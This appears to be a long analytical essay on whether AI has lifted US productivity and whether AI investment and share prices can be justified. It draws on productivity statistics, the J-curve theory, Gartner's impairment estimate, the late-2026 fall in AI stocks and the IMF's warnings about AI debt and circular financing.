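| | 2025 Q3 | 2025 Q4 | 2026 Q1 | 2026 Q2 | Four quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labor productivity | 4.55% | 2.33% | 0.08% | 1.20% | 2.04% |
| TFP | 3.52% | 1.02% | 0.18% | −0.34% | 1.10% |
| Utilization | 1.16% | 0.72% | 2.32% | 1.85% | 1.51% |
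| TFP, adjusted for utilization | 2.35% | 0.30% | −2.13% | −2.19% | −0.42% |

Slok's preferred measure fell by 0.42% over the year, so he was right that it showed no sign of a boost from AI. But taken literally, the last row means American businesses got steadily worse at using their workers and equipment during the first half of 2026, which is hard to believe. The estimate of utilization may be part of the problem. It rose fastest in the first quarter of 2026, when output grew at an annual rate of only 0.96%, and companies don't usually work their employees harder when business is slow.

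The series is also too noisy to show the effect many economists expect. In February, Fortune (2026) reported that the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group Slok had cited, put AI's contribution at 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points of TFP growth a year. The Congressional Budget Office assumed 0.1 points. Adjusted TFP growth fell more than four points between the third quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026. An effect of 0.2 points would take many years to stand out from swings of that size, so Slok's chart is evidence against an AI boom but not against the modest gain in the forecasts he cited.

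### Labor productivity has sped up

Output per hour outside farming has grown by 2.3% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% a year over the previous business cycle, from 2007 to 2019. These figures come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), published on 8 December. After almost seven years of faster growth, an hour of work produces about 5% more than it would have at the old rate. But the recent rate is barely above the 2.2% average since 1947, and it looks high mostly because growth in the 2010s was so weak.

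In the third quarter of 2026, labor productivity grew at an annual rate of 4.9%, the fastest since 2020. Output rose at the same rate, and hours did not change. Slok couldn't have known this in October, but one quarter's growth proves little. The first estimate of productivity growth was 3.6%. Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026), which discusses the quarter's first GDP estimate, attributed most of the improvement on the previous quarter to inventories (goods that companies had produced but not sold). Over the year to the third quarter, labor productivity grew by 2.4%.

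The bureau also reports figures for nonfinancial corporations, a group closer to Slok's "corporate America". Their labor productivity rose by 5.0% over the year and their profit per unit of output by 18.7%. National accounts leave out gains on shares, so Alphabet's and Amazon's stakes in AI developers did not inflate the profit figure. But the group includes Nvidia and the other AI suppliers, and the totals don't separate them from the companies that buy AI.

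Revisions can also change estimates of longer-run productivity growth. Early in 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics cut its estimates of hours worked from the second quarter of 2024 to the third quarter of 2025. Its output estimates stayed the same, so estimated productivity growth for the whole cycle rose from 2.0% to 2.2% a year. The Productivity Institute's *Q1 2026* (2026) warns that the records behind such revisions omit unauthorized immigrants who are still working. If statisticians miss 1% of hours, they overstate output per hour by about 1%.

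In *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation* (2026), San Francisco Fed economist Huiyu Li compared the recent period with two earlier ones. The table shows Li's figures for average annual growth.

| Period | Output per hour | Adjusted TFP |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 to 2004 | 3.3% | 2.0% |
| 2005 to 2022 | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| 2023 to mid-2026 | 2.5% | 0.7% |

Labor productivity growth has risen by one percentage point since the middle period, but total factor productivity (TFP) accounts for only 0.2 points of that. More capital and more intensive use of it account for roughly 0.6 points. In the late 1990s, by contrast, TFP also rose strongly.

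The figures also imply that the adjusted series grew about 1.2% a year from early 2023 to mid-2025, then fell over the following year. If AI had caused the earlier growth, the series should have grown faster as AI use spread.

The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) nevertheless finds a reason for hope in the 1990s. Its statistical model sorts the past into periods of high and low productivity growth and estimates which kind the economy is in now. For the end of 2025, the model put the probability of a high-growth period at 57% using labor productivity, but only 21% using adjusted TFP. The two weak quarters since then have probably lowered the 21%. Labor productivity also pulled ahead of TFP from mid-1996, early in what turned out to be a boom. With data only up to 1997, the model gave a much lower probability that a boom had begun than it did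 with the full data.

### More capital or fewer hours?

The same economists suggest that AI investment may have given workers better tools, including software and computing capacity. Data centers would then be an important reason labor productivity growth has sped up, even if TFP has not risen.

But capital per hour can also rise because hours grow more slowly. In *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, Philip Luck of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, compares the period up to 2025 with 2013 to 2019. Annual growth in labor input was about 1.3 percentage points lower in the later period. Capital growth also slowed, despite the AI boom. With a capital share of 40%, the slowdown in labor would add about 0.5 points a year to labor productivity growth, before subtracting the effect of slower capital growth. That is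 most of the contribution that Li attributes to capital and utilization together.

Big technology companies are spending enormous sums on data centers, but data centers are still a small part of the country's capital. According to the San Francisco Fed, capital input grew at an annual rate of 2.9% in late 2025 and 3.2% in the second quarter of 2026, so the spending may only now be starting to show up in the national figures.

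Luck thinks productivity grew faster mainly because of "hoarded labor", meaning workers whom companies kept on through 2020 and 2021 in case demand recovered. When companies later ran down this surplus, they produced the same amount in fewer hours. The industries that had kept the most surplus workers also slowed the growth of their hours the most after 2022. Luck then tested six measures of each industry's exposure to AI, including one built from about two million conversations with Claude. None predicted which industries had slowed the growth of their hours or whose productivity had grown faster through 2024.

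This is good evidence against a large AI effect before 2025, but it is of little use for judging the better models that came later. The hoarding explanation also gets weaker with time, because companies can let the same surplus workers go only once. It is hard to see why workers hired before 2021 would still be raising productivity in late 2026. If companies had mostly been letting people go, unemployment should also have risen, but Li reports that it has stayed close to 4.1% since late 2024 because the supply of workers slowed along with demand for them.

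### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

Much of the acceleration came too early for AI to be the main cause. The period of faster growth since 2019 includes almost three years before ChatGPT's release. Even in June 2025, when output per hour had been growing quickly for more than two years, only 9% of firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI to produce goods or services.

If AI users account for a third of employment, their productivity would have to rise by about three percentage points a year more than everyone else's for AI to add one point a year to national productivity. The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues reported much smaller gains. The finance chiefs' estimates were higher, but they would still fall short if they applied only to AI users.

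The industries that contributed most to productivity growth were also not always the ones that use AI most. Çakır Melek and Miller, at the Kansas City Fed, calculated each industry's contribution by combining its productivity growth with its share of the economy. From late 2022 to mid-2025, the weakest contributors, which made up about 64% of the economy, together added nothing on net. The four largest contributors were retail, information, professional services and real estate. Retail and real estate are not among the heaviest users of AI.

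AI could still be a cause of concentrated productivity growth, since a new technology may help early adopters first. Çakır Melek and Miller found that productivity tended to grow about two percentage points a year faster in industries where AI use was ten points higher. But those industries may have been growing faster anyway, and AI use explained less than 3% of the variation in how much industries' contributions to productivity growth had changed since the 2010s. Manufacturing's contribution rose more than the information sector's, although manufacturers reported less AI use.

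Li's more recent comparison gives a similar result. AI use is highest in professional services, information, finance and education. Of these four, only professional services now contributes clearly more to growth than it did before the pandemic. That sector includes computer systems design, where AI could well be helping.

The pandemic brought other possible causes. Shops moved more of their sales online, which could help explain why retail did so well, and working from home may have saved companies time and office space. Both changes began early enough to explain growth before ChatGPT, but they spread fastest in 2020 and 2021, so they are a less obvious explanation for an acceleration that started in late 2022.

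The tight labor market that followed may fit the dates better. Many workers moved to better jobs after the pandemic and have stayed in them. Matthew Martin of Oxford Economics argues in Marketplace's *Worker productivity is rising, but compensation hasn't kept up* (2026) that people get better at their jobs the longer they stay. He also credits heavy investment in equipment and research. Nobody has cleanly separated these causes, and several could have contributed.

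### Brynjolfsson's case that the gains have arrived

Erik Brynjolfsson, a Stanford economist who has studied how computers affect productivity for decades, disagrees with Slok. In February 2026 he argued in the Financial Times that AI's gains were now visible in the national figures. He estimated that productivity grew by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double the average annual rate over the previous decade, and thought the economy was moving from investing in AI to benefiting from it.

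His main evidence was that output had kept growing while companies hired very few people. The economy grew by 2.2% in 2025 and employers added only about 15,000 jobs a month, according to The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*. That is about 180,000 jobs in a year, an increase of roughly 0.1%, so output per job must have risen by about 2%.

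Luck would reply that a recovery without much hiring looks like this whatever the technology. After the 2009 financial crisis, output per hour also jumped because hours fell faster than output. In the late 1990s, by contrast, output growth rose from its usual 3% a year to about 5%. There has been no such rise recently, with output outside farming growing by 2.6% and hours by 0.2% in the year to the third quarter of 2026.

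The figures since February give Brynjolfsson's argument only modest support. Companies used far more AI in 2026 than in 2025, so if AI was already driving productivity, productivity growth should have increased. Growth nearly stopped in the first quarter, recovered a little in the second and jumped in the third. Productivity grew 2.4% over the latest year, which is good but below Brynjolfsson's estimate for 2025.

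*The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, argues that official statistics understate productivity in the early years of a major technology, which could explain the weakness in total factor productivity.

### Solow's paradox and the J-curve

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Businesses had been buying computers for years, but productivity growth was slow. It surged in the mid-1990s, and economists have cited the delay ever since when a new technology disappoints.

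Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson's explanation is that a new technology needs a lot of investment that statisticians don't count. A company has to retrain its staff, clean up its data and redesign its processes before a computer or an AI model is much use. The statistics record an investment when the company buys a machine, but if its employees spend a year redesigning how they handle insurance claims, the statistics mostly record their hours as an input and don't count the new process as output.

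Suppose an insurer has 100 employees who each handle one batch of claims a day. Five of them spend two years redesigning the process, which then lets everyone work 6% faster.

| Year | Handling claims | Redesigning | Batches a day | Measured productivity growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | |
| 1 | 95 | 5 | 95 | −5.0% |
| 2 | 95 | 5 | 95 | 0.0% |
| 3 | 100 | 0 | 106 | +11.6% |

Measured productivity falls first and rises later, which gives the curve its J shape. The statistics understate productivity in the first year because they miss the value of the redesign. They overstate the gain in the third year, showing a rise of 11.6% although the new process is only 6% better.

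The redesign reduces growth only in the first year, when the hidden investment increases. In the second year, the insurer spends just as much time on the redesign, but productivity stops falling. The J-curve can hold down measured growth year after year only if companies put more effort into reorganizing each year.

If true TFP grew by 1% in the year to mid-2026 while the adjusted measure fell by 0.42%, hidden investment must have risen by about 1.4% of business output. With labor at 60% of costs, that would be almost an extra hour a week for every full-time worker, on top of the time they spent on reorganization the year before. Some companies may have done that, but it seems too much for the whole economy, given that the executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey used AI for only an hour and a half a week. The J-curve might explain part of the weakness, and noise probably explains much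 of the rest.

Earlier technologies took a long time to pay off. Mary Daly, president of the San Francisco Fed, noted in a letter (San Francisco Fed, 2026) that almost 100 years passed between the first generation of electric current in the 1830s and electricity's boost to productivity growth. That count starts with laboratory discoveries, so it is a poor comparison for AI, which companies can already buy. According to the website Price of Thinking, factories waited about forty years to benefit from electric motors because engineers at first just replaced the steam engine with one large motor.

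A Goldman Sachs analysis by an economist named Peng found that the personal computer was a small drag on productivity for four years, brought clear gains only after eight, and had its peak effect of about 0.6 percentage points in year 12. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the same schedule, starting with ChatGPT in 2022, would put AI's payoff in about 2030 at the earliest and its peak around 2034. The schedule is rough even for computers, since it puts their peak in 1993, twelve years after the PC's 1981 launch, and the national productivity surge came a few years later.

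In February, Slok said "Maybe not" about the J-curve, citing price competition among AI developers in Apollo's *Waiting for the AI J-Curve*. That competition is a reason to doubt the developers' profits, but hardly the J-curve, which is about how companies use a technology. Peng found that gains from PCs took so long partly because important components, such as semiconductors, stayed expensive, so cheap AI should shorten the wait.

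The J-curve theory predicts weak productivity figures now and strong ones later, so almost any result can be made to fit it unless there is a deadline. If the theory is right, companies that redesigned their work around AI in 2024 or 2025 should pull ahead of similar companies by about 2030. It would count against the theory if they didn't, or if surveys found that companies had never spent much time on reorganizing. An earlier test would come if companies stopped increasing that effort. The drag on measured growth should then disappear almost at once, and if TFP stayed flat for several more years, hidden investment could not explain it. A rise in national productivity wouldn't show that AI was paying off if most of the rise came from industries that barely use it.

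## How AI share prices depend on customers' profits

Share prices depend on the profits investors expect, so AI shares can fall long before any national statistic changes. In two notes in the summer of 2026, Slok argued that AI shares could fall a long way if companies outside tech took years to profit from AI. By December many had fallen sharply, but investors gave other reasons as well as some of Slok's.

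### From a bank's margin to Nvidia's share price

Slok wrote on 30 June that AI companies' share prices reflect assumptions about future earnings. Those earnings depend on customers continuing to buy AI, and he thinks customers will buy less if they don't see a return soon. He looks for that return in higher profit margins at the S&P 493. He took companies' efforts to economize on tokens as an early warning.

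A customer's money passes through several companies. A bank, for example, pays a software company or an AI developer. That company rents computing from a hyperscaler (a company that runs very large data centers, such as Microsoft, Amazon or Google), and the hyperscaler buys chips from Nvidia. Nvidia is paid when the hyperscaler equips the data center, so its sales today depend on how much hyperscalers expect customers like the bank to spend later.

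This makes chipmakers' sales very sensitive to changes in expected demand. Suppose a hyperscaler owns 100,000 chips and replaces 20,000 a year. If it expects demand to grow by 50%, it orders 70,000 chips. If it expects growth of only 25%, it orders 45,000. The order shrinks by 36% even though the hyperscaler still expects demand to grow quickly.

### What a delay costs shareholders

If a company will earn the same profit every year forever, starting next year, its value is:

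value today = annual profit / discount rate

The discount rate is the yearly return that investors demand. At 10%, a profit of $100 a year forever is worth $1,000. If the profit starts five years later, it is worth about $621 ($1,000 / 1.1^5).

| Delay | Value today | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1,000 | |
| Five months | $961 | 4% |
| Two years | $826 | 17% |
| Five years | $621 | 38% |

Slok compared a payoff in five months with one in five years. Probably few investors expected hospitals and utilities to profit from AI within five months. If they expected a payoff in two years and it takes five, the loss is 25%. Slok's chart of expected and actual earnings diverging through 2029 was an illustrative scenario, according to The Decoder, so it doesn't help establish how long the delay will be.

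The loss can be much worse for a company that has to build data centers first, because it must pay for them on schedule even if customers come late. If the company spends $600 now to earn the $100 a year, the project is worth $400 more than it cost if the profit starts next year, but only $21 more if it starts five years later.

Chips also wear out or become obsolete. A chip that earns $100 a year for five years is worth $379 at the same discount rate. If customers arrive two years late and the chip still has to be replaced after year five, it is worth $206, or 46% less.

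Most of the big technology companies would make a lot of money without AI. If AI accounts for 30% of a company's value, a five-year delay in AI profits lowers its share price by about 11%. Slok's statement that the value of AI companies "rests entirely" on margins at the S&P 493 applies much better to a company that only rents out AI chips than to Microsoft.

### Why free cash flow matters

Free cash flow is the cash a company's operations bring in, minus what it spends on buildings and equipment. In Apollo's 9 July note on a slower payoff, Slok reported that analysts on average expected hyperscalers' free cash flow to more than double over the coming years. He wrote that if the payoff came late, the increase would too, while spending the companies had already committed to would go ahead. Earnings would then disappoint, shares in the Magnificent Seven would fall and pull the index down, and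 hyperscalers would have to borrow more.

Alphabet reported free cash flow of about −$5.9 billion for one quarter, its first negative figure as a public company, according to the newsletter Eurodollar University.

A hyperscaler's free cash flow is a small difference between two large numbers, so a modest change in either can double it or wipe it out. Suppose a hyperscaler's operations bring in $200 billion and it spends $180 billion on data centers, leaving $20 billion in free cash flow. If it cuts that spending by 10%, free cash flow rises to $38 billion, even with no new AI customers. If its operations instead bring in 10% less than expected, free cash flow falls to zero. A doubling of free cash flow would therefore be good evidence of a payoff only if the hyperscalers were still building at the same pace.

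Goldman Sachs expects global AI investment to grow from $1.1 trillion in 2026 to $1.8 trillion in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Goldman Projects Global AI Investment Will Reach $1.8 Trillion in 2027* (2026). With investment growing by more than 60% in a year, the investing companies' free cash flow can rise soon only if their sales grow extremely fast.

### If models become cheap and interchangeable

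Slok also worries that AI could be useful to everyone and still earn its suppliers too little. He wrote in June that if the cost of tokens falls toward zero for most uses, there won't be enough revenue for all the hyperscalers, even if demand for computing surges.

Customers who can easily switch models will not pay much more than a model costs to run. Goldman Sachs's chief executive, David Solomon, said, "There's very little that we do where we need frontier models" (Lichtenberg 2026, *Goldman Sachs CEO David Solomon on AI's economic impact*). If a bank that can afford the best models rarely needs them, a supermarket probably doesn't either. Slok pointed out in July that, among the 20 most-used models, Chinese ones were handling more tokens than American ones. Token counts exaggerate the Chinese models' share of spending because many of them are cheap, and most of what Ramp's customers spend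 on models still goes to the most advanced ones.

Cheap tokens hurt the companies that develop models more directly than the companies that own data centers. Suppose an AI chip rents for $3 an hour and produces a million tokens in that time. Better software then raises its output to ten million tokens an hour, and competition cuts the price per token by 90%. If customers use ten times as many tokens, data center owners still collect $3 an hour on every chip. If customers use only five times as many, half the chips sit idle.

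The fall in token prices that Ramp measured doesn't by itself mean that hyperscalers will run short of revenue. Slok claims this could happen even if demand for computing surges, but that would also require supply to grow faster than demand. Otherwise, the owners of scarce chips could charge more to rent them out. With $1.8 trillion of investment expected in 2027, an oversupply is plausible.

### Who else could pay for AI

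Companies in the S&P 493 can keep buying AI even if their margins don't rise. In the earlier example, a company's rivals had all cut their prices. AI only restored the company's margin, but cancelling AI would have cost it $4 on every unit sold. A company can also earn more at the same margin. If AI helps it sell 10% more and it still keeps 10% of sales as profit, its profit rises by 10%, but Slok's chart shows a flat line.

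AI suppliers also currently get most of their revenue from customers outside the S&P 493. Companies in the S&P 493 employ roughly 26 million people. If these companies all spent $100 per employee a year on AI, which SemiAnalysis thinks is more than the median Fortune 500 company spends, the total would be $2.6 billion. The real total must be higher, because a few members, such as Uber, spend far more than the median, but OpenAI and Anthropic together took in $27 billion in the third quarter alone. Slok's argument therefore has to be about where future growth will come from.

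Start-ups are the most obvious other customers, but much of their money comes from investors, who will want it back. A start-up that uses AI to write contract software has to sell that software, and if it sells to banks and insurers, the S&P 493 are still paying for the AI indirectly. AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic also buy enormous amounts of computing, using money from customers or investors. This spending can sustain hyperscalers' sales for several years, but investors will eventually stop funding it if outside customers don't take over.

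Consumer revenue depends less on business profits, because people don't need to make money from a chatbot to pay for it. A billion subscribers at $20 a month would pay $240 billion a year, but that is only about an eighth of what Goldman expects companies to invest in AI in 2027, and many users will never pay $20.

Slok is therefore wrong to make everything depend on margins at the S&P 493, but AI companies probably need ordinary businesses to spend far more on AI than they do now. Those businesses are unlikely to do that unless they think AI earns them more than it costs.

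### Hatzius's view that the investment will pay off

Jan Hatzius of Goldman Sachs expects AI's customers to earn more. Lichtenberg reports that his base case is that the investment "will ultimately pay off", both in productivity and in profits across the economy. Hatzius expects part of the payoff to come from labor market disruption, as companies do the same work with fewer people. The link he found between AI use and weaker employment outside manufacturing would be an early sign of this, if AI is the cause.

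Hatzius acknowledged the risks. He estimated that gains on AI shares had added 0.4 percentage points to US consumer spending growth over the past year, because people who feel richer spend more. He expected this boost to shrink gradually, or quickly if AI shares kept falling. He also warned that job losses from AI would hurt the economy in the short run.

His measure of success is broader than Slok's, and I think it is better for judging whether AI is worth the money to the country. Profits across the economy include those of private companies, new businesses and the AI suppliers themselves. AI could raise those profits even if the S&P 493's margin stayed at 10%.

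But a shareholder also needs to know when the payoff will come, and "ultimately" could mean a long time. Goldman's comparison with the personal computer put AI's payoff in about 2030 at the earliest. At a discount rate of 10%, a four-year delay cuts the value of a steady profit by 32%. Hatzius could be right about the economy and people who bought AI shares at their peak could still lose a lot of money. Goldman also has an interest in AI's success, because it has a $500 million program with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta to bring AI to small businesses.

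The two economists' views are closer than the headlines about them in October suggested. According to Buteau's *Lessons from Torsten Slok*, Slok said on a Barron's podcast six days after his "zero" note that "we should ultimately expect to see that investment payoff". For Slok, too, the main question was when the payoff would come. He also said that many S&P 493 companies were spending a lot of money, including on tokens, which is hard to reconcile with his note's description of them pulling back.

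### Gartner's estimate of possible write-downs

On 14 October the research firm Gartner (2026) estimated that more than $3.5 trillion of spending on AI infrastructure could be exposed to impairment by the end of 2030 if AI providers kept spending at their current pace. An impairment is a write-down of an asset that is worth less than its value in the company's books.

Gartner compared the revenue that data-center owners need with the revenue it expects them to get. Hong (2026), in *The AI boom is nearly $5 trillion short of paying for itself*, gives the main figures:

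| Gartner's figures | Amount |
|---|---|
| AI capital spending, 2025 to 2030 | $7.5 trillion |
| Revenue that data-center owners need through 2030 | $8.5 trillion |
| Revenue that Gartner expects them to get, at most | $3.6 trillion |
| Shortfall | $4.9 trillion |

The $8.5 trillion would cover the announced capital spending, the cost of financing it and a 12% return on the money invested.

Spread evenly over six years, $8.5 trillion is about $1.4 trillion a year. If the S&P 493 paid a third of that, their AI bill would be roughly $18,000 per employee, or 2.6% of sales. If labor costs are 20% of sales, these companies would have to cut those costs by 13% to break even. The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expected AI to raise sales per employee by 1.4% over three years.

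Gartner's shortfall depends heavily on how much of customers' AI spending goes to data-center owners. Gartner expects them to receive no more than 30% of AI revenue, because most companies that sell AI products own few data centers. If the owners' $3.6 trillion is 30% of the total, customers would spend about $12 trillion on AI, which is more than the owners need. A 50% share would give the owners $6 trillion and cut the shortfall by about half. Companies like OpenAI spend much of their revenue renting computing power, and if Gartner's 30% leaves out that rent, it is too low.

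A data center can also miss a 12% return without having to be written down. Under American accounting rules, a company first adds up the cash it expects the data center to bring in over its remaining life, without discounting it. It normally writes the data center down only if that total is less than its book value. A data center with a book value of $10 billion that will bring in $11 billion after running costs is a poor investment, but it passes this test. Gartner's phrase "exposed to impairment" is appropriately cautious, and the $3.5 trillion is not a forecast of losses.

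The pace of spending also matters, because companies that expect too few customers can cancel data centers they haven't built yet. Most of the spending in Gartner's forecast falls between 2027 and 2030. Cancellations would protect the hyperscalers and hurt Nvidia.

Even if the spending continues, Gartner expects data-center owners to reach the 12% return no earlier than the end of 2032, according to *$3,5trn of AI infrastructure spend risks being exposed to impairment* (Gibson, 2026). Amazon or Microsoft could wait that long because they have other large businesses. Most neoclouds, smaller companies such as CoreWeave that mainly rent out AI computing, can't. Gartner predicts that more than 80% of neoclouds will stop operating independently by 2030.

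### The fall in AI shares from October to December 2026

The Nasdaq Composite, a technology-heavy share index, reached a record on 6 October. By 5 November it had fallen 11.9%, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*. Ehsan (2026) reported in *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* that chip shares fell more than 10% in both October and November, the first time since 2008 that they had done so in two consecutive months.

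The table shows two of the days on which AI shares fell sharply:

| Change on the day | 5 November | 4 December |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −4.4% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq Composite | −5.5% | −2.4% |
| PHLX chip index | −12.3% | −6.4% |
| Nvidia | −9.3% | −7.8% |

The chip index figures come from *Semiconductor Plunged in Thursday's Market Rout* (International Business Times, 2026) and *Chip Stocks Plunge as the SOX Falls 6.4%* (Ehsan, 2026). Shares in Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Alphabet fell only 2% to 4% on 5 November. Chipmakers would suffer most if investors expected hyperscalers to build less, as in the example of the 70,000 chips.

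Politics was the immediate cause that day. The Democrats had just won the midterm elections, and investors feared that they would slow the construction of data centers, according to Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026). Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that pauses in construction could put around 30% of the data-center capacity expected for 2028 at risk. This supply problem would exist even if every bank in the S&P 493 were making large profits from AI. A shortage of data centers would also let the existing ones charge more.

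Investors also worried about the return on AI spending and about financing for the neoclouds, two of which, CoreWeave and Nebius, had lost at least half their value since 6 October. Of the reasons given for the fall, doubt about returns is closest to Slok's explanation, but Reuters described it as an existing worry about AI shares, and nobody can say how much it contributed.

Higher interest rates had also put downward pressure on AI share prices for months. Long-term rates in developed economies had risen by about one percentage point on average since early 2026, according to Lichtenberg. If the discount rate rises from 10% to 11%, the $100 profit that starts next year loses 9% of its value, and the one that starts five years later loses 13%. Rates can't explain the falls on 5 November and 4 December, though, because the yield on ten-year US government bonds fell on both days.

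Some of the movement in share prices had little to do with AI's customers. In late November, chip shares soared when Nvidia reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive, then lost most of the gain the next day, according to Ehsan's *Chip Stocks Just Pulled a Whipsaw* (2026). On 4 December, Nvidia fell after a report that it would probably file its quarterly accounts late. Huang had faced hostile questions in the Senate the day before, according to The Straits Times' *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (2026).

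The other bad news on 4 December fits Slok's argument better. OpenAI's annualized revenue was nearly 20% short of its fourth-quarter goal, and its newest model had drawn little enthusiasm, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). Oracle's shares fell to their lowest level in more than three years. Customers may have decided that AI wasn't worth more money, as Slok would expect. Or they may have moved to Anthropic or to cheaper models, and OpenAI could have missed an ambitious target without losing sales.

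The Nasdaq closed that day at 24,187, about 12% below its October record. In the simple model, which discounts a steady profit at 10% a year, a 12% fall corresponds to a delay of about 16 months, far less than Slok's five years. The comparison is crude because many Nasdaq companies have little to do with AI and some of the fall had other causes.

In July, Slok warned that a fall in the Magnificent Seven would spread to the rest of the S&P 500. That seemed to be happening on 5 November, when even the Dow Jones Industrial Average, which depends less on technology, fell 3.4%. But on 4 December more shares in the S&P 500 rose than fell, according to Associated Press' *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026). The index still lost 1.5% because its largest members are AI companies, while the supermarket chain Kroger gained 3.2% after reporting better profits than analysts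 expected.

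## The IMF's warning about AI debt and financial stability

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) warned in October 2026 that debt was becoming a bigger part of the AI boom. A fall in AI shares needn't do much harm to people who don't own them, but debt can spread the losses. The Nasdaq lost more than three quarters of its value between 2000 and 2002, and the United States had only a mild recession. The crash of 2008 did far more damage because banks and other investors had bought mortgage debt with borrowed money, and their losses reduced lending to everyone else.

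The warning came in the IMF's *Global Financial Stability Report, October 2026*, published on 13 October, eleven days before Slok's note. *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026) summarizes the report for the IMF and lists three growing risks: a market correction that starts with AI, a sharper rise in government bond yields, and cyberattacks. These risks can make each other worse. For example, higher bond yields push down the value of AI shares and of the bonds that investors pledge as collateral for loans.

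The IMF had become more worried over the previous year. In October 2025 it warned that a few companies dominated the stock market much more than during the dot-com bubble, according to The Irish Times' *Stock market 'concentration risk' now higher than dot-com bubble period, IMF warns* (2025). In April 2026 the IMF still thought that the effect of the AI industry's financing deals on financial stability "appears modest currently". By November its managing director, Kristalina Georgieva, was describing a world economy "standing on one leg, on the AI leg", according to Wilkins (2026) in *Economists Horrified by What AI Industry Has Done to Global Economy*.

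### How much of the world economy depends on AI investment

On the same day as the stability report, the IMF raised its forecast for world growth in 2026 from 3.0% to 3.1%, despite a war in the Middle East that had kept oil above $100 a barrel. *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (Lawder, 2026) attributes the increase mainly to AI investment. That investment helped countries that build AI systems, and especially hardware suppliers such as South Korea, Malaysia, Mexico and Thailand.

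Growth has also become concentrated. In April, 54 economies accounted for 95% of world growth. By October, the number had fallen to 32, according to Xinhua's *IMF edges up 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1 pct* (2026). The United States and China make up more than three quarters of net import demand for chips and other AI equipment, so if a few American companies decide to build less, a Malaysian factory could sit idle.

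The IMF's forecasts already assume that the boom in AI demand will moderate, according to Kurtenbach (2026) in *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*, so the IMF's concern is a sharper slowdown. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) has a table of forecasts for a "Commodity and Bond Market Scenario", which covers the other major current risks. The AI-led correction appears in the stability report, as part of a stress test for banks.

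### From disappointing profits to forced sales

The IMF's sequence starts when AI investment or profits turn out weaker, or less lasting, than investors expected. According to JRJ's *IMF报告警告全球经济与金融风险* (2026) ("IMF report warns of global economic and financial risks"), the IMF sees growing evidence that this could happen in two ways. Companies may be able to adopt AI successfully even if the hyperscalers invest far less than they do now, or the economic gains may be smaller than people hope.

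The first would hurt data-center owners even if AI worked well for its users, much as Slok warned in June. The second would hurt both owners and users.

Share prices would fall next, and a few companies would account for much of the loss. JRJ reports that the Magnificent Seven now make up more than 35% of the S&P 500, up from 12% a decade ago. If their shares fell by 30% and no others moved, the index would drop by about 10.5%, compared with 3.6% ten years ago. Someone with $100,000 of retirement savings in an S&P 500 fund has over $35,000 in these seven companies, perhaps without choosing to invest in AI.

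Borrowing then makes the losses larger. Suppose a hedge fund buys $100 million of AI shares with $40 million of its own money and $60 million borrowed from a bank. The bank requires the fund's stake to stay above 30% of the shares' value.

| | Before | After shares fall 20% | After the forced sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of shares | $100 million | $80 million | $66.7 million |
| Debt | $60 million | $60 million | $46.7 million |
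| Fund's own stake | $40 million | $20 million | $20 million |
| Stake as share of value | 40% | 25% | 30% |

A 20% fall in the share price has cost the fund half its money. It also has to sell $13.3 million of shares, a sixth of those it has left, even if its managers think they are cheap. The sale pushes the price down a little more, and other funds that borrowed to buy the same shares may then have to sell too.

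Hedge funds' gross share positions and investors' margin loans (money borrowed to buy shares) together equal about 15% of advanced economies' GDP, according to *IMF says $1.4tn in circular AI deals could deepen a market correction* (Stan, 2026). That figure overstates the AI risk because it covers all kinds of shares, and gross positions include bets that prices will fall. But the total has grown since 2024, and AI companies have grown as a share of the market.

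The AI companies are borrowing too. Hyperscalers now account for 10% of the world's new investment-grade bonds, the kind that rating agencies consider fairly safe, compared with less than 1% in 2024. Stan reports that their free cash flow is falling fast as they build, so they increasingly need to borrow. The IMF sees possible vulnerabilities among other AI companies, such as neoclouds, which have more debt and less profit.

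Suppose a neocloud has data centers worth $10 billion and debts of $8 billion. If the data centers lose a quarter of their value, they are worth $7.5 billion, so the shareholders have nothing left and the lenders are $500 million short. If the debts were only $2 billion, the same loss would still leave enough to repay the lenders in full.

Finally, the losses spread to the wider economy and to other countries. Households that feel poorer spend less, and companies that can't raise money cancel data centers. Vamvakidis, a deputy director at the IMF, said that the rest of the world's exposure to American assets, especially AI ones, was at a record high. Outside the United States, the IMF expects Asian markets to suffer most, and Britain and the euro area somewhat less. JRJ gives an example from the day of the report, when news of progress at a Chinese memory chip maker hit South Korean technology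 companies.

### Circular financing

In a circular deal, an AI company invests in or lends money to a customer, and the customer commits to buying from that company. The IMF reviewed 14 such deals announced since 2023.

| The IMF's 14 deals | Amount |
|---|---|
| Equity investments | about $300 billion |
| Debt | $650 billion |
| Debt owed by the companies that received investment | about $320 billion |
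| Future purchases promised in return | $1.4 trillion |

The investors, mostly hyperscalers, were financially stronger than the companies they backed. Stan reports that a few recipients account for most of the financing and most of the promises.

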